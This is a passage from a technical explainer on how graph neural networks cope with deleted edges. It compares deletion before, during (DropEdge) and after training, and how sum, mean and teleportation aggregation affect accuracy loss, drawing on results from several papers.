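A GCN without edges does the same computation as an MLP, but here its weights come from training with edges, so the last two columns differ. On Cora the stripped GCN beats the MLP by 7.8 points, probably because only a tenth of the papers had labels for training. The MLP learned only from the words of those papers, while the GCN also learned from the words of their neighbours, and its weights retained what it had learned after the edges were removed. On Arxiv the stripped GCN is 12.3 points worse than the MLP, because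 its weights are fitted to vectors averaged over several papers.

Performance can also drop mainly after most of the edges are gone. On Photo, deleting the first 75% of the edges lowers performance by 1.4 points, and deleting the last 25% lowers it by another 5.9. On Arxiv, the drops are 9.0 and 18.7 points. A curve that stops at 50% deletion therefore leaves out most of the drop.

On CS, accuracy falls until three quarters of the edges are gone, then rises above where it started. The MLP beats the GCN with all edges present, so the edges lower accuracy overall on this graph. The dip probably occurs because an average over many co-authors is steady, but a scientist whose one remaining co-author is from another field gets a vector that is about half wrong. With no co-authors left, the network uses only the scientist's own features, which are very informative in this graph.

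### Before training: what the edges add

Deleting edges before training lets the network learn to rely more on node features. With no edges at all, a GCN should match the score of an MLP, which on Arxiv would mean about 56% instead of 44%.

Coşkun, Siegl and colleagues (2025), in *Informed, but Not Always Improved*, deleted edges to test whether biological background knowledge helps GNNs recognise cancer subtypes. The nodes in their graphs are mainly genes, and the edges are known interactions between genes or proteins, taken from databases. Every tumour sample has the same graph, with its own measurements as node features, and the network classifies the whole sample. For two published models, Li24 and MPK-GNN, they removed a growing share of the edges at random, up to 100%, and averaged ten runs at each step.

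Accuracy hardly changed, even with no edges left. The only visible loss was 1.4%, for a version of Li24 on data covering many cancer types. Logistic regression, which uses no graph, outscored both models. Li24 also contains an MLP that reads the measurements directly, and an MLP of the same depth, used alone, did about as well as the version of Li24 with graph attention. The models were barely using the graph, so the flat curves don't show that they are robust.

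To see what happens when edges do matter, Coşkun and colleagues built an artificial graph with two clusters of 16 nodes. Each node is connected to every other node in its cluster and to none in the other cluster. In each sample, the nodes of one cluster take their values from an "active" distribution and those of the other from an "inactive" one, and the network has to identify the active cluster. The two distributions overlap by about 90%, so a cluster's average is much better evidence of which distribution it came from than any single value.

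On this graph, accuracy stayed level until about 30% of the edges were deleted, then fell. The GCN dropped below the MLP at 70% deletion. GATv2, a network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, still beat the MLP by 2.6% at 90%. With every edge deleted, both matched the MLP.

The level stretch makes sense because the clusters have many spare edges. Each node starts with 15 neighbours and has about 10.5 left after 30% deletion. At that point, only about one in 40,000 pairs of nodes within a cluster is more than two steps apart, so a three-layer network can still collect values from almost the whole cluster. Concentrated losses did more harm, and isolating just two nodes put the GCN below the MLP, although that removes only 29 of a cluster's 120 edges (24%).

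It is fairly clear that Coşkun and colleagues retrained the models after each deletion, though they don't say so outright. In a companion test, when they added many false edges, some training runs failed and the training loss did not fall, which could only happen if they trained on the altered graphs. The match with the MLP at 100% deletion also suggests retraining.

### What a flat curve means

The curves for the cancer graphs and the artificial clusters both had flat stretches, but for different reasons. The clusters' edges were useful but redundant, so the remaining edges still carried the same information after a third were deleted, whereas the cancer graphs' edges added little to begin with. The first 30% of the curve is not enough to tell these cases apart.

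If the intact network scores no better than the feature-only baseline, the edges weren't improving its score. If it scores clearly better and the curve stays flat before falling towards the baseline, the edges are redundant. The need to see that fall is another reason to run the test all the way to 100% deletion, even if nobody expects to lose that many edges in practice.

Testing a second model on the same damaged graphs can also help show whether robustness comes from the model or the graph. *G-NAC* (2026) presents a clustering method that links each data point to a list of neighbours. Deleting up to half of the entries in these lists and refitting caused no detectable loss. The deletion did not affect a simpler spectral method on the same lists either, so *G-NAC* attributes the robustness to redundancy in the lists, not to its own method. It also notes that refitting after each deletion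 tests the fitting procedure, a caveat that more papers should include.

However, that experiment probably removed a smaller share of edges than its deletion rate suggests. It deleted entries before making the graph undirected, a step that keeps an edge if either of two points lists the other. When two points list each other and each entry has a 50% chance of being deleted, the edge between them disappears only 25% of the time.

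### An early test with false edges

Fox and Rajamanickam (2019), in *How Robust Are Graph Neural Networks to Structural Noise?*, retrained a network on damaged graphs six years before Coşkun and colleagues, but they added edges instead of deleting them. Their graph is a ring of 999 nodes with 333 five-node "houses" attached to it. Each node belongs to one of six classes according to its position in this structure, such as the roof of a house. The only node feature is the degree, so the network can't rely on the features if the structure becomes unreliable, which makes this a much harsher test than one on Cora.

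On the clean graph, a three-layer GIN classified the nodes almost perfectly after training on only one labelled node per class. Fox and Rajamanickam added random edges, kept the labels as they were and retrained with 20 labelled nodes per class. With 25% more edges, the average F1 score was below 50%. F1 combines the share of a class's nodes that the network identifies with the share of its predictions for that class that are right, and here it is averaged over the classes. The clean graph has 3,996 edges, so adding 25% creates 999 false ones. If these can fall anywhere, about half of all nodes get at least one. A node that gains an edge may look exactly like a node of another class, which makes the low score less surprising.

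At 15% noise, adding labels raised F1 until it levelled off at 70–72%, with somewhere between 64 and 128 labelled nodes per class. Training on a second noisy graph, made by the same random process and with all its labels known, helped at every noise level. The largest gains in median F1, relative to training without the second graph, were 59% when false edges could join only nodes within two hops of each other and 26% when they could join any two nodes. Training on ten smaller noisy graphs gave gains of up to 38% and 20%, respectively.

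Training on noisy graphs explains only part of this gain, because the extra graph also added 2,664 labelled nodes to a training set of 120. Fox and Rajamanickam call the result an upper bound for their setting. They could also generate new graphs because they knew the rule that produced the clean one. A tester with a single real citation graph can't do this, but can delete edges to make as many damaged copies as needed.

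### During training: DropEdge

DropEdge deletes a new random set of edges from the graph at each training step. Rong and colleagues introduced it to make deep GCNs work. A GCN layer averages each node with its neighbours, so after many layers the vectors of all nodes become similar and the classifier can no longer separate them, which is called *over-smoothing*. Deleting edges slows this averaging. Varying the graph also makes the network less likely to overfit, or fit details of the training data that don't hold elsewhere. Rong and colleagues reported consistent gains for five architectures on Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and the much larger Reddit graph.

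DropEdge at a rate of 0.5 differs from deleting half the edges before training. *Tackling Over-Smoothing for General Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020), a follow-up on DropEdge, points out that a network trained on one sparser graph sees that same graph at every step, while DropEdge draws a new subset of edges each time. With DropEdge, practically every edge is used about 100 times over 200 steps, so the network doesn't permanently lose any information.

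Later results confirm that DropEdge helps deep networks, but show little benefit for shallow ones. In tests on Cora by Lee and colleagues, DropEdge raised a 20-layer GCN from 64.2% to 73.9% and a four-layer one from 82.0% to 82.5%. Their two-layer GCN scored 83.4% without DropEdge and 83.3% with it, almost ten points above the 20-layer GCN with DropEdge. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *ADEdgeDrop*, found small gains for a two-layer GCN on seven of eight graphs, between 0.1 and 1.1 points, and a loss of 0.8 points on Actor. Lee and colleagues tuned their plain GCN extensively, and suspect that methods like these look better when the plain GCN has had little tuning.

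All of those scores are for intact graphs. Training with DropEdge did little to help networks cope with edges deleted afterwards. With half the edges deleted, scores with and without DropEdge differed by at most 0.6 points on each of Lee and colleagues' 12 graphs. The largest benefit at any level of deletion was 2.9 points, on a graph of Wikipedia articles with every edge deleted. However, they tuned for accuracy on the intact graph, and a higher DropEdge rate might have given more robustness but somewhat lower accuracy.

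### Why practice with missing edges helps so little

Lee and colleagues explain the result by splitting the quantity that DropEdge minimises into two parts. Let $P(y|G)$ be the true class probabilities of a node, $Q(y|G)$ the network's prediction on the intact graph, and $Q(y|\tilde G)$ its prediction on a graph with some edges deleted. Training with DropEdge reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between $P(y|G)$ and $Q(y|\tilde G)$. Adding and subtracting $\log Q(y|G)$ gives

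$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(y|G)\,\|\,Q(y|\tilde G)\big) = \underbrace{D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(y|G)\,\|\,Q(y|G)\big)}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_P\big[\log Q(y|G) - \log Q(y|\tilde G)\big]}_{\text{robustness}}$$

The first term is the error on the intact graph. (This "bias" is unrelated to the learned constant of that name in a network layer.) The second is the extra error that the missing edges cause. If the network gives a paper's true class a probability of 0.8 on the intact graph and 0.5 after deletion, the total loss is $-\ln 0.5 = 0.69$, of which 0.22 is bias and 0.47 is the extra error from deletion.

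$P$ is unknown for unlabelled nodes, so Lee and colleagues replaced it in the second term with the network's own prediction, which turns the term into $D_{\text{KL}}(Q(y|G)\,\|\,Q(y|\tilde G))$. They tracked both terms on Pubmed's test data while training a GCN. DropEdge made the robustness term smaller, as intended, but the bias term grew by about as much, so the total barely changed. The predictions became more consistent but less accurate.

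They trace this trade-off to the aggregation step. Suppose a GCN layer runs on two versions of a graph, with normalised adjacency matrices $\hat A_1$ and $\hat A_2$ and incoming node vectors $H_1$ and $H_2$. The difference between the aggregated vectors is

$$\hat A_1 H_1 - \hat A_2 H_2 = \hat A_1 (H_1 - H_2) + (\hat A_1 - \hat A_2) H_2$$

Bounding each part gives their result for layer $l$:

$$\|H_1^{(l)} - H_2^{(l)}\|_2 \le C_1 \|H_1^{(l-1)} - H_2^{(l-1)}\|_2 + C_1\, |V|\, \|\hat A_1 - \hat A_2\|_2$$

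Here $C_1$ depends on the layer's weights and its nonlinear function, and $|V|$ is the number of nodes. The norm $\|\cdot\|_2$ of a matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. An MLP has only the first term, so identical inputs give identical outputs. A GCN has both terms. In its first layer, both versions start from the same features, so the first term is zero and the whole difference comes from the changed edges. Later layers pass this difference on and add to it.

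The bound shows where the problem arises, but it doesn't predict how much a deletion will reduce accuracy. It is an upper limit, and the factor $|V|$, which is 2,708 on Cora, makes it very loose. The size of the matrix change is also a poor guide to harm. *On the Informativeness of Structural Stability Bounds for GNNs* (2026), which studies bounds of this type for GIN, compares four ways of deleting 10% of the edges. On Cora, the deletions an attack algorithm chose to harm the predictions changed the matrix least. Deleting edges in the graph's densely connected core or edges that many shortest paths run through changed it most.

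### The aggregation buffer

Lee and colleagues' remedy is to leave a trained GCN as it is and add a small correction to each aggregation step:

$$(D + I)^{-1} H^{(0:l-1)} W^{(l)}$$

$H^{(0:l-1)}$ concatenates a node's original features with its vectors from all earlier layers, $W^{(l)}$ is a new weight matrix, and $D$ contains the node degrees. The correction uses the node's own vectors and divides the result by its degree plus one, so it grows as the node loses neighbours. For a paper with four citation links, the factor is 1/5. It rises to 1/2 if the paper loses three of them and to 1 if it loses all four.

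The original weights stay frozen while this *aggregation buffer* is trained. The buffered network is trained to reproduce the original GCN's predictions on labelled training nodes, and to keep its predictions on all nodes the same when DropEdge deletes edges. The original weights provide accuracy and the new ones provide consistency, so the same parameters no longer have to serve both goals.

| Graph | Network | Intact | 50% deleted | All deleted |
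|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Plain GCN | 83.4% | 79.6% | 72.6% |
| Cora | With DropEdge | 83.3% | 79.1% | 72.3% |
| Cora | With buffer | 84.8% | 84.3% | 84.2% |
| Arxiv | Plain GCN | 71.8% | 68.0% | 44.1% |
| Arxiv | With DropEdge | 71.7% | 68.1% | 44.6% |
| Arxiv | With buffer | 72.4% | 70.0% | 53.6% |
| Actor | Plain GCN | 30.2% | 31.1% | 33.7% |
| Actor | With DropEdge | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.8% |
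| Actor | With buffer | 30.6% | 31.3% | 30.8% |

Over 12 graphs and five deletion levels, the buffered GCN beat both alternatives in 56 of 60 cases. Twelve of those cases used intact graphs, so it won 44 of the 48 in which edges were deleted. Three of the four losses came on Actor, where edges are harmful and the plain GCN improves as they are deleted. The buffer learned to keep its predictions the same, so it treats even improvements as errors.

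On Cora, the buffered GCN scores 84.2% with no edges, which looks too good next to the 64.9% of an MLP given the same word features. The score is probably so high because the consistency training covers all nodes, including the test papers. This training doesn't use the test papers' labels, but it teaches the buffer to predict from a paper's words what the network predicted when it also had the paper's citations. With 1,433 word features and only 2,708 papers, the buffer can nearly memorize the network's prediction for each paper. That is much harder on Arxiv, which has 128 features for 169,343 papers, and the buffered GCN without edges scores below the MLP's 56.4% there.

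This test is valid if the deployed model will be used on the same nodes with some of their edges missing. It gives little assurance about how the model will handle papers added after training. Testing that requires keeping some nodes out of the graph during training, then deleting edges around them when they are added.

The buffer seems to improve accuracy beyond the effect of the new training goal. When Lee and colleagues used the same goal to fine-tune all the weights of an ordinary GCN, accuracy on the intact graph rose by 0.3 points on Pubmed and 0.4 on Arxiv and fell by 0.2 on CS. With the buffer and frozen weights, the gains were 1.1, 0.6 and 1.7 points, respectively.

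### Tasks where DropEdge does harm

Some predictions depend on nodes many hops away, and there DropEdge may be the wrong kind of practice. Singh, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Random Edge-Dropping on Over-Squashing in Graph Neural Networks*, calculated how DropEdge changes the influence of one node's features on another's vector. They used a GCN without nonlinear functions that averages each node with its neighbours. If a node has degree $d$ and DropEdge deletes edges at rate $q$, the expected weight on the node's own vector is

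$$\frac{1 - q^{d+1}}{(1-q)(d+1)}$$

and the neighbours share the rest equally. For a node with four neighbours and $q = 0.5$, its own weight rises from 0.20 to 0.39 and each neighbour's falls from 0.20 to 0.15. The losses multiply along a path. If every node on the way has four neighbours, a node six hops away keeps only about 20% of its influence in a six-layer network.

In Singh and colleagues' experiments, higher DropEdge rates improved accuracy on Cora and Citeseer but reduced it on Chameleon, Squirrel and TwitchDE, three graphs whose edges often join nodes of different classes. The calculation is convincing, but the experiments support it only indirectly, because Singh and colleagues assume that these three graphs need information from distant nodes. DropEdge could also reduce accuracy on them for some other reason. Lee and colleagues' results don't help settle the question, since they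 give two scores for DropEdge on the intact Squirrel graph, 38.4% in one table and 41.7% in another.

In a bachelor's thesis, *From Multi-Class to Multi-Label*, Andrei (2026) tested DropEdge on nodes that can have several labels, as a protein can have several functions. Over a large set of artificial graphs, DropEdge lowered the average F1 score by 0.003 at a rate of 0.1 and by 0.029 at 0.7, and it didn't help deep networks. Andrei argues that these networks underfit because many labels share one vector per node and each gets a weak training signal, which deleting edges weakens further. The average losses are small, and within any one condition the scores varied between random graphs by more than the effect, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. On DBLP, a real co-authorship graph, F1 fell by 0.047 even at the lowest rate.

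### Working out the timing when a paper does not give it

The clearest papers state when they delete edges relative to training. *Learning Graph Foundation Models on Riemannian Graph-of-Graphs* says that it deletes edges only at evaluation, and *G-NAC* says that it refits after every change. Such statements can be easy to miss, so the appendices and captions are worth reading too. Fox and Rajamanickam, for example, mention retraining in a figure caption. Remarks about training runs that failed on damaged graphs, like those of Coşkun and colleagues, are almost as clear as an explicit statement.

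If a paper doesn't say when the edges were deleted, the best clue is the score with all edges deleted. If it matches the score of an MLP of similar size on the same split, the network probably trained on the damaged graph. A clear gap in either direction suggests that the weights were fixed before the edges were deleted, as in the results of Lee and colleagues on Cora and Arxiv. This clue doesn't help when the edges add almost nothing, because deleting them before or after training then gives about the same score.

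A curve with "drop rate" on its horizontal axis may not come from a deletion test. Andrei plots F1 against the DropEdge rate used in training and scores every network on the full graph. This looks like a degradation curve, but the downward slope means that training with DropEdge lowered F1. The plot doesn't show how the networks cope with missing edges.

If the code is public, it shows exactly when edges are deleted. If it deletes them before the training loop and trains a new model for each deletion rate, the corruption is at training time. If it deletes them after the loop, just before scoring, the corruption is at test time. Deletion inside the loop is DropEdge or a similar method.

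Sometimes a tester can't determine from a paper when the edges were deleted. Chen and colleagues remove between 5% and 40% of the edges at random and call this an attack, but they don't say whether they retrained the networks, and their curve stops too early for a comparison with an MLP. A tester can still use such a curve to rank the methods within one paper, but should not compare its losses with those from another paper until they have confirmed the timing from the code or with the researchers.

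## How sum, mean and teleportation change the loss

When edges are deleted after training, a network applies the same weights to fewer neighbours. The resulting loss of accuracy depends heavily on the aggregation rule. When Rao and colleagues deleted every edge from three citation graphs, GIN, which sums its neighbours' vectors, lost 30% to 50% of its accuracy, while GCN and APPNP, which weight neighbours by degree, lost 5% to 14%.

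Each percentage is a *relative drop*, the loss of accuracy divided by the accuracy on the intact graph. A fall from 80% to 60% is a relative drop of 25%.

### The test on three citation graphs

Rao and colleagues used this test to check their own model, the Graph Hopfield Network, which alternates between smoothing over the edges and retrieving patterns from a learned memory. They compared it with GCN, APPNP and GIN as baselines. They tuned each model separately on each graph, used the standard splits and averaged the results over ten seeds. The table gives the relative drops after deleting half of the edges and after deleting all of them.

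| Network | Cora, half | Cora, all | Citeseer, half | Citeseer, all | Pubmed, half | Pubmed, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 5.9% | 13.6% | 5.5% | 9.7% | 2.2% | 4.8% |
| APPNP | 6.1% | 12.5% | 3.0% | 6.3% | 2.3% | 5.5% |
| GIN | 12.7% | 44.1% | 16.5% | 49.9% | 10.3% | 30.5% |
| Hopfield, flat memory | 6.5% | 15.5% | 10.2% | 19.5% | 1.8% | 4.6% |
| Hopfield, grouped memory | 5.6% | 13.5% | 8.1% | 14.2% | 2.5% | 6.1% |

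Multiplying by the clean scores in the same paper converts the drops into approximate accuracies. Each cell gives the accuracy with all edges, half the edges and no edges.

| Graph | MLP | GCN | APPNP | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 60.0% | 82.2 → 77 → 71 | 82.8 → 78 → 72 | 77.5 → 68 → 43 |
| Citeseer | 60.6% | 72.2 → 68 → 65 | 72.4 → 70 → 68 | 63.8 → 53 → 32 |
| Pubmed | 73.4% | 79.4 → 78 → 76 | 80.3 → 78 → 76 | 77.6 → 70 → 54 |

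The clean scores may come from a different tuning run than the drops, so the converted figures could be slightly off. On Amazon Photo, where the paper gives clean scores from two runs, the scores differ by at most 0.4 points, which is too small to affect any conclusion below.

### Fixed weights, and a loss larger than the lost information

Rao and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the networks after deleting edges, but the scores make it fairly clear that they didn't. If they had retrained without edges, all three networks should have matched the MLP's 60% on Cora, just as Coşkun and colleagues' networks matched their baseline. Instead they scored 71%, 72% and 43%. The GCN's relative drop of 13.6% is also close to the 12.9% in Lee and colleagues' fixed-weight test.

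GIN's 43% is odd because deleting edges leaves the papers' words intact, and an MLP gets 60% from those words alone. So about half of GIN's 34-point loss is what any network might lose without citations. The other half comes from weights that no longer suit their input. On Citeseer and Pubmed, GIN already falls below the MLP with half of the edges left.

### A sum shrinks

Suppose each edge survives with probability $1-p$, and let $N'(v)$ be the neighbours that node $v$ still has. Then

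$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{u \in N'(v)} h_u\Big] = (1-p)\sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u$$

so deleting half of the edges halves the sum, on average, for every node whatever its degree.

If a node has eight neighbours and every node has the single feature 1, GIN with $\epsilon = 0$ adds the node's own value to the sum and gets 9. With half of the edges deleted it gets 5 on average, and with none left it gets 1.

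The next layer makes this worse. If every node has degree 8 and the first layer's MLP passes its input through unchanged, the second layer's sum is 81 on the intact graph, 27 on average after half of the edges are deleted, and 1 after all of them are. The average is 27 rather than 5 × 5 because a neighbour that is still linked to the node has at least that one edge left. Corso, Cavalleri and colleagues (2020) point out in *Principal Neighbourhood Aggregation for Graph Nets* that a factor that is linear in the degree at each layer becomes exponential over several layers. A deep GIN should therefore be more fragile than a shallow one.

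A smaller input can lead to a wrong prediction because each layer adds learned biases. In a network with only weights and ReLUs, halving the input would halve every class score, so the highest score would stay the highest. With biases, a unit in the next layer might compute $\text{ReLU}(0.5x - 3)$. On the intact graph, $x = 9$ and the unit outputs 1.5. At $x = 5$ or $x = 1$, it outputs 0 and no longer contributes to the prediction.

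Random edge deletion preserves a neighbour sum's evidence about the neighbours' classes much better than it preserves the sum's size. *Revisiting Neighborhood Aggregation in Graph Neural Networks for Node Classification* (2024) gives the statistics of this sum. If node $v$ has $n_q$ neighbours in class $q$, and the average feature vector of that class is $\mu_q$, the sum has expected value $\sum_q n_q \mu_q$ and covariance proportional to the node's degree. Random deletion reduces every $n_q$ by the same factor on average, so the expected sum gets shorter but points in the same direction.

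Deleting edges makes the sum noisier relative to its length. If all $d$ neighbours belong to one class, the expected sum grows with $d$ and its standard deviation with $\sqrt{d}$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to $\sqrt{d}$. Going from eight neighbours to four lowers it by 29%. The same is true of the mean, because dividing by the number of neighbours scales signal and noise equally. Sum and mean aggregation therefore lose the same evidence about the neighbours' features, but the sum also loses the neighbour count and changes size.

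### A mean keeps its level but gets noisier

If $m$ of a node's $d$ neighbours survive, and every set of $m$ is equally likely, the average over the survivors has the same expected value as the average over all $d$. Its variance, for a single feature, is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{S^2}{m}\Big(1 - \frac{m}{d}\Big), \qquad S^2 = \frac{1}{d-1}\sum_{u \in N(v)} (h_u - \bar h)^2$$

where $\bar h$ is the average over all $d$ neighbours. This is the standard formula for sampling without replacement. With neighbours of 2, 4 and 6, as in the earlier example, $\bar h = 4$ and $S^2 = 4$. If two survive, the average can be 3, 4 or 5, with a variance of 2/3. If only one survives, it can be 2, 4 or 6, with a variance of 8/3. The expected value is 4 in both cases.

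This works only while some neighbour survives. Under independent deletion a node loses all its neighbours with probability $p^d$, and many implementations then return zero. The expected average is therefore $(1 - p^d)\,\bar h$. For a node of degree 8 at $p = 0.5$ that is 99.6% of the intact value, while the sum keeps 50%. For a node of degree 1, both keep 50%, because the average of one neighbour is the same thing as the sum. The advantage of averaging comes from nodes with several neighbours. (It also applies only to missing edges. One outlier behind a false edge can distort a mean as arbitrarily as a sum, as Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) point out in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*.)

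The extra noise alone can do damage. *GNN-VPA* (Schneckenreiter, Freinschlag and colleagues, 2024) compares summing and averaging for independent neighbour vectors with mean zero and variance 1. A sum of $N$ such vectors has variance $N$, and an average has variance $1/N$. When a node goes from eight neighbours to one, the variance of its sum falls from 8 to 1, while the variance of its average rises from 1/8 to 1. A network that averages then applies weights fitted to smooth averages to raw, noisy vectors.

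That is probably why the GCN that Lee and colleagues tested on Arxiv performed worse than an MLP once the graph's edges were gone. Its relative drop was 39%, almost as large as GIN's on Cora. Degree-normalised aggregation held up well on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, but that doesn't mean it will on every graph.

### GCN is only roughly a mean

The weights in a GCN's weighted sum add up to 1 when a node and its neighbours all have the same degree, and this stays true if they all lose edges at the same rate. With unequal degrees, the total can be far from 1. For a hub with 99 neighbours that have no other edges, the hub's weights add up to about 7.0 and each neighbour's to about 0.57. After all edges are deleted, every total is 1, so the hub's aggregated vector may shrink sevenfold while its neighbours' vectors grow. On a graph with strong hubs, edge deletion can therefore change the scale of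 a GCN's aggregated vectors, somewhat as it does in GIN.

The effect of edge deletion is also harder to correct in a GCN than in a sum. *RADE* (Saber and Salehi-Abari, 2026) derives the corrections for training on randomly altered graphs. For a sum, deletion multiplies every edge's expected weight by $1-p$, so dividing by $1-p$ corrects it. For a GCN, the expected weight depends on the random degrees at both ends of the edge, so no single factor corrects every edge.

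RADE deletes and adds edges during training, then tests the network on the intact graph. This reverses the mismatch in a deletion test, where the network is trained on the intact graph and tested with edges missing. On the Flickr graph, a GCN with fixed deletion and addition rates scored 0.83 points below the full method. When RADE's correction was also removed, the GCN scored 2.90 points below. The correction thus raised the score by about two points, even though a GCN's weights are already normalised.

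### Teleportation helps a little at each step

When every edge is deleted, $\hat{A}$ is the identity matrix and each APPNP step computes $(1-\alpha)H + \alpha H = H$, so the network returns its preliminary prediction from the features regardless of the number of steps. On Cora, this prediction is correct for about 72% of the test papers, compared with 60% for the MLP. The difference is probably because APPNP's feature network, like a GCN, also learned from neighbouring papers during training.

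When only some edges are deleted, teleportation makes the change at each step slightly smaller. In the running example, losing the neighbour with the value 6 lowers the GCN's weighted sum from 2.96 to 2.30, a change of 0.66. The result of one APPNP step with $\alpha = 0.1$ falls from 2.76 to 2.17, a change of 0.59, which is 10% smaller. Rao and colleagues tried $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.2, so teleportation could reduce the change by at most 20% per step in their experiments.

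An effect that small is hard to see in the results of Rao and colleagues. Without edges, APPNP has a lower relative drop than GCN on Cora (12.5% against 13.6%) and a higher one on Pubmed (5.5% against 4.8%). Only the gap on Citeseer, 6.3% against 9.7%, looks like more than noise. Rao and colleagues give no spread for the drops, and APPNP also differs from GCN in doing all its learning before it propagates anything. Their results separate sum aggregation from degree-normalised aggregation, but provide very little evidence about teleportation.

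To measure the effect of teleportation, a tester could train APPNP at several values of $\alpha$ and compare how much accuracy each model loses when edges are deleted. At $\alpha = 1$ the network ignores edges, so deleting them cannot lower its accuracy, but that accuracy would be about 60% on Cora.

### Injectivity or size?

Rao and colleagues instead attribute GIN's losses to its *injective* sum aggregation, which never gives the same result for two different collections of neighbour vectors. A sum can be injective, but an average can't because it discards the number of neighbours. In their view, GIN exploits the graph's structure as fully as possible, so it has the most to lose when that structure is removed.

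Edges help GIN less than they help GCN on the intact graph, so that explanation is incomplete. GIN beats the MLP by 17.5 points on Cora, 3.2 on Citeseer and 4.2 on Pubmed, while GCN beats it by 22.2, 11.6 and 6.0. On Citeseer, GIN loses about 32 points without its edges, ten times the 3.2 points they had added. GIN may still rely heavily on structure, since a network can depend on edges without gaining much from them, but most of the loss comes from something other than losing useful information.

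Injectivity also says nothing about how far the output moves when an edge disappears. It only requires that the output be different. Corso and colleagues prove that an average multiplied by any injective function of the neighbour count can still tell apart neighbourhoods of limited size, provided that the possible feature values are countable. They propose a logarithm, which grows much more slowly than the count itself. Schneckenreiter and colleagues divide the sum by the square root of the count and prove that this is as expressive as the plain sum. Here is what each rule returns for the node with eight neighbours of value 1, leaving out the node's own value and any constant factors:

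| Rule | Can distinguish counts | 8 neighbours | 4 neighbours | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Yes | 8 | 4 | −50% |
| Sum divided by $\sqrt{d}$ | Yes | 2.83 | 2 | −29% |
| Mean times $\ln(d+1)$ | Yes | 2.20 | 1.61 | −27% |
| Mean | No | 1 | 1 | 0% |

If injectivity makes a network fragile, the first three rules should all do badly in a deletion test. If size makes it fragile, the two middle rules should perform between the sum and the mean.

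One result gives some support to Rao and colleagues' view that GIN relies on structure. When they masked half of the node features on Amazon Photo instead of deleting edges, GIN fell only from 92.6% to 91.1%, while GCN fell from 89.7% to 81.2%. A simple version of the size explanation has trouble accounting for this, because masking half of the features also halves the expected sum in the first layer, which evidently did GIN little harm.

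Deleting half of Photo's edges also lowered GIN's score by only 3.0 points, though its sums shrank by the same factor as on Cora. So a smaller sum isn't harmful in itself. The loss probably depends on whether the training nodes had sums of that size. Photo's training set contains 60% of its nodes, and its products have anywhere from a few neighbours to very many, so a product that drops from 31 neighbours to 15 still resembles many that GIN trained on. Cora has only 140 labelled training papers, and none of the three citation graphs could have prepared GIN for a graph where every sum is empty.

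The modified size explanation fits the results better than injectivity does. But Rao and colleagues' comparison can't show which explanation is right, because GIN and GCN differ in much more than how they aggregate. GIN has an MLP in every layer, with more weights and biases to overfit on a small training set. It also treats a node's own vector differently.

### Tests that swap only the aggregator

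No published edge-deletion test seems to compare networks that differ only in their aggregator. Two studies from 2026 make this comparison for other purposes.

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, trained a network to carry out breadth-first search, which starts at one node and marks its neighbours as reached, then their neighbours, and so on. The training graphs had at most 16 nodes. The hardest test graphs were long chains of 16-node groups, with every node linked to all the others in its group. All 23 seeds solved these graphs perfectly when the network averaged neighbouring nodes' states, but 15 failed when it summed them and nothing else changed. A second way of training the network gave 10 failures with sums and none with averages.

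They then tested whether the size of the sums explains the failures. Nodes in the hard graphs have 15 to 18 neighbours, while the median in training was 5. Without retraining, they replaced the sum over neighbours' hidden states, one of the two sums in each network, with five times the average, which brings it back to a typical training size. This repaired 15 of the 25 failing networks and broke one of the 21 working ones. With both sums rescaled, 8 of the 25 still failed, so size explains a good part of the failures but not all of them.

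This is the best evidence available, but its setting is quite different from Rao and colleagues'. The degrees increased instead of decreasing, and the network applied the same layer dozens of times, so a small error in size had many more chances to grow than the two it would have in a two-layer GIN.

Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *When Design Rules Break*, stayed closer to ordinary node classification. They trained a two-layer GIN with a sum and with a mean on 24 intact graphs, ten seeds each, keeping everything else the same. The sum won on all three citation graphs:

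| Graph | GIN with sum | GIN with mean |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 75.5% | 68.6% |
| Citeseer | 60.9% | 56.7% |
| Pubmed | 77.4% | 75.8% |
| Amazon Photo | 89.9% | 33.3% |

A GIN with a mean aggregator scores 68.6% on Cora, while a GCN scores about 82%. Changing the aggregator therefore doesn't make a GIN equivalent to a GCN, and the rest of the architecture strongly affects any comparison between them.

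The network with the mean scored only 33% on Photo. It had barely learned anything, so it would look misleadingly robust in a test that deletes edges. When Sharma and Sharma repeated the comparison with batch normalisation, which rescales every feature to a standard size during training, the gap on Photo shrank from 56.6 points to 14.4. Most of the gap therefore came from the size of the vectors rather than from what a sum can express.

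Two other papers support parts of the argument. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, a 2025 paper on proving robustness, computes upper and lower limits on a network's internal values when an attacker may delete edges. The gap between the limits was widest for sum aggregation and grew much wider with each layer, as the 9 and 81 in the example suggest. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation*, a 2026 paper that reviews work on changes in graph size, describes a proof by Yehudai and colleagues that a network can fit its training graphs perfectly and still fail on larger ones. It attributes the failure to changes in local structure, such as degrees, rather than to any limit on what the network can represent.

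### How to run the missing test

The tester should train four versions of a single GIN design, one for each rule in the table above, on the same splits and seeds. Each version needs its own learning rate because the rules produce vectors of different sizes. Every version should first beat the MLP on the intact graph, since otherwise it shows no benefit from the edges that the damage could take away. The tester should then fix the weights and run all four versions on the same damaged graphs.

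Replacing the sum in GIN with a mean reduces the change in output size but doesn't eliminate it. In the example with eight neighbours, the layer adds the node's own 1 to an average of 1 and gets 2. The output stays at 2 as long as at least one neighbour remains. Deleting every edge halves it to 1, whereas the sum falls by a factor of nine. Averaging over the node and its neighbours together, as GCN roughly does, gives 1 however many edges are deleted.

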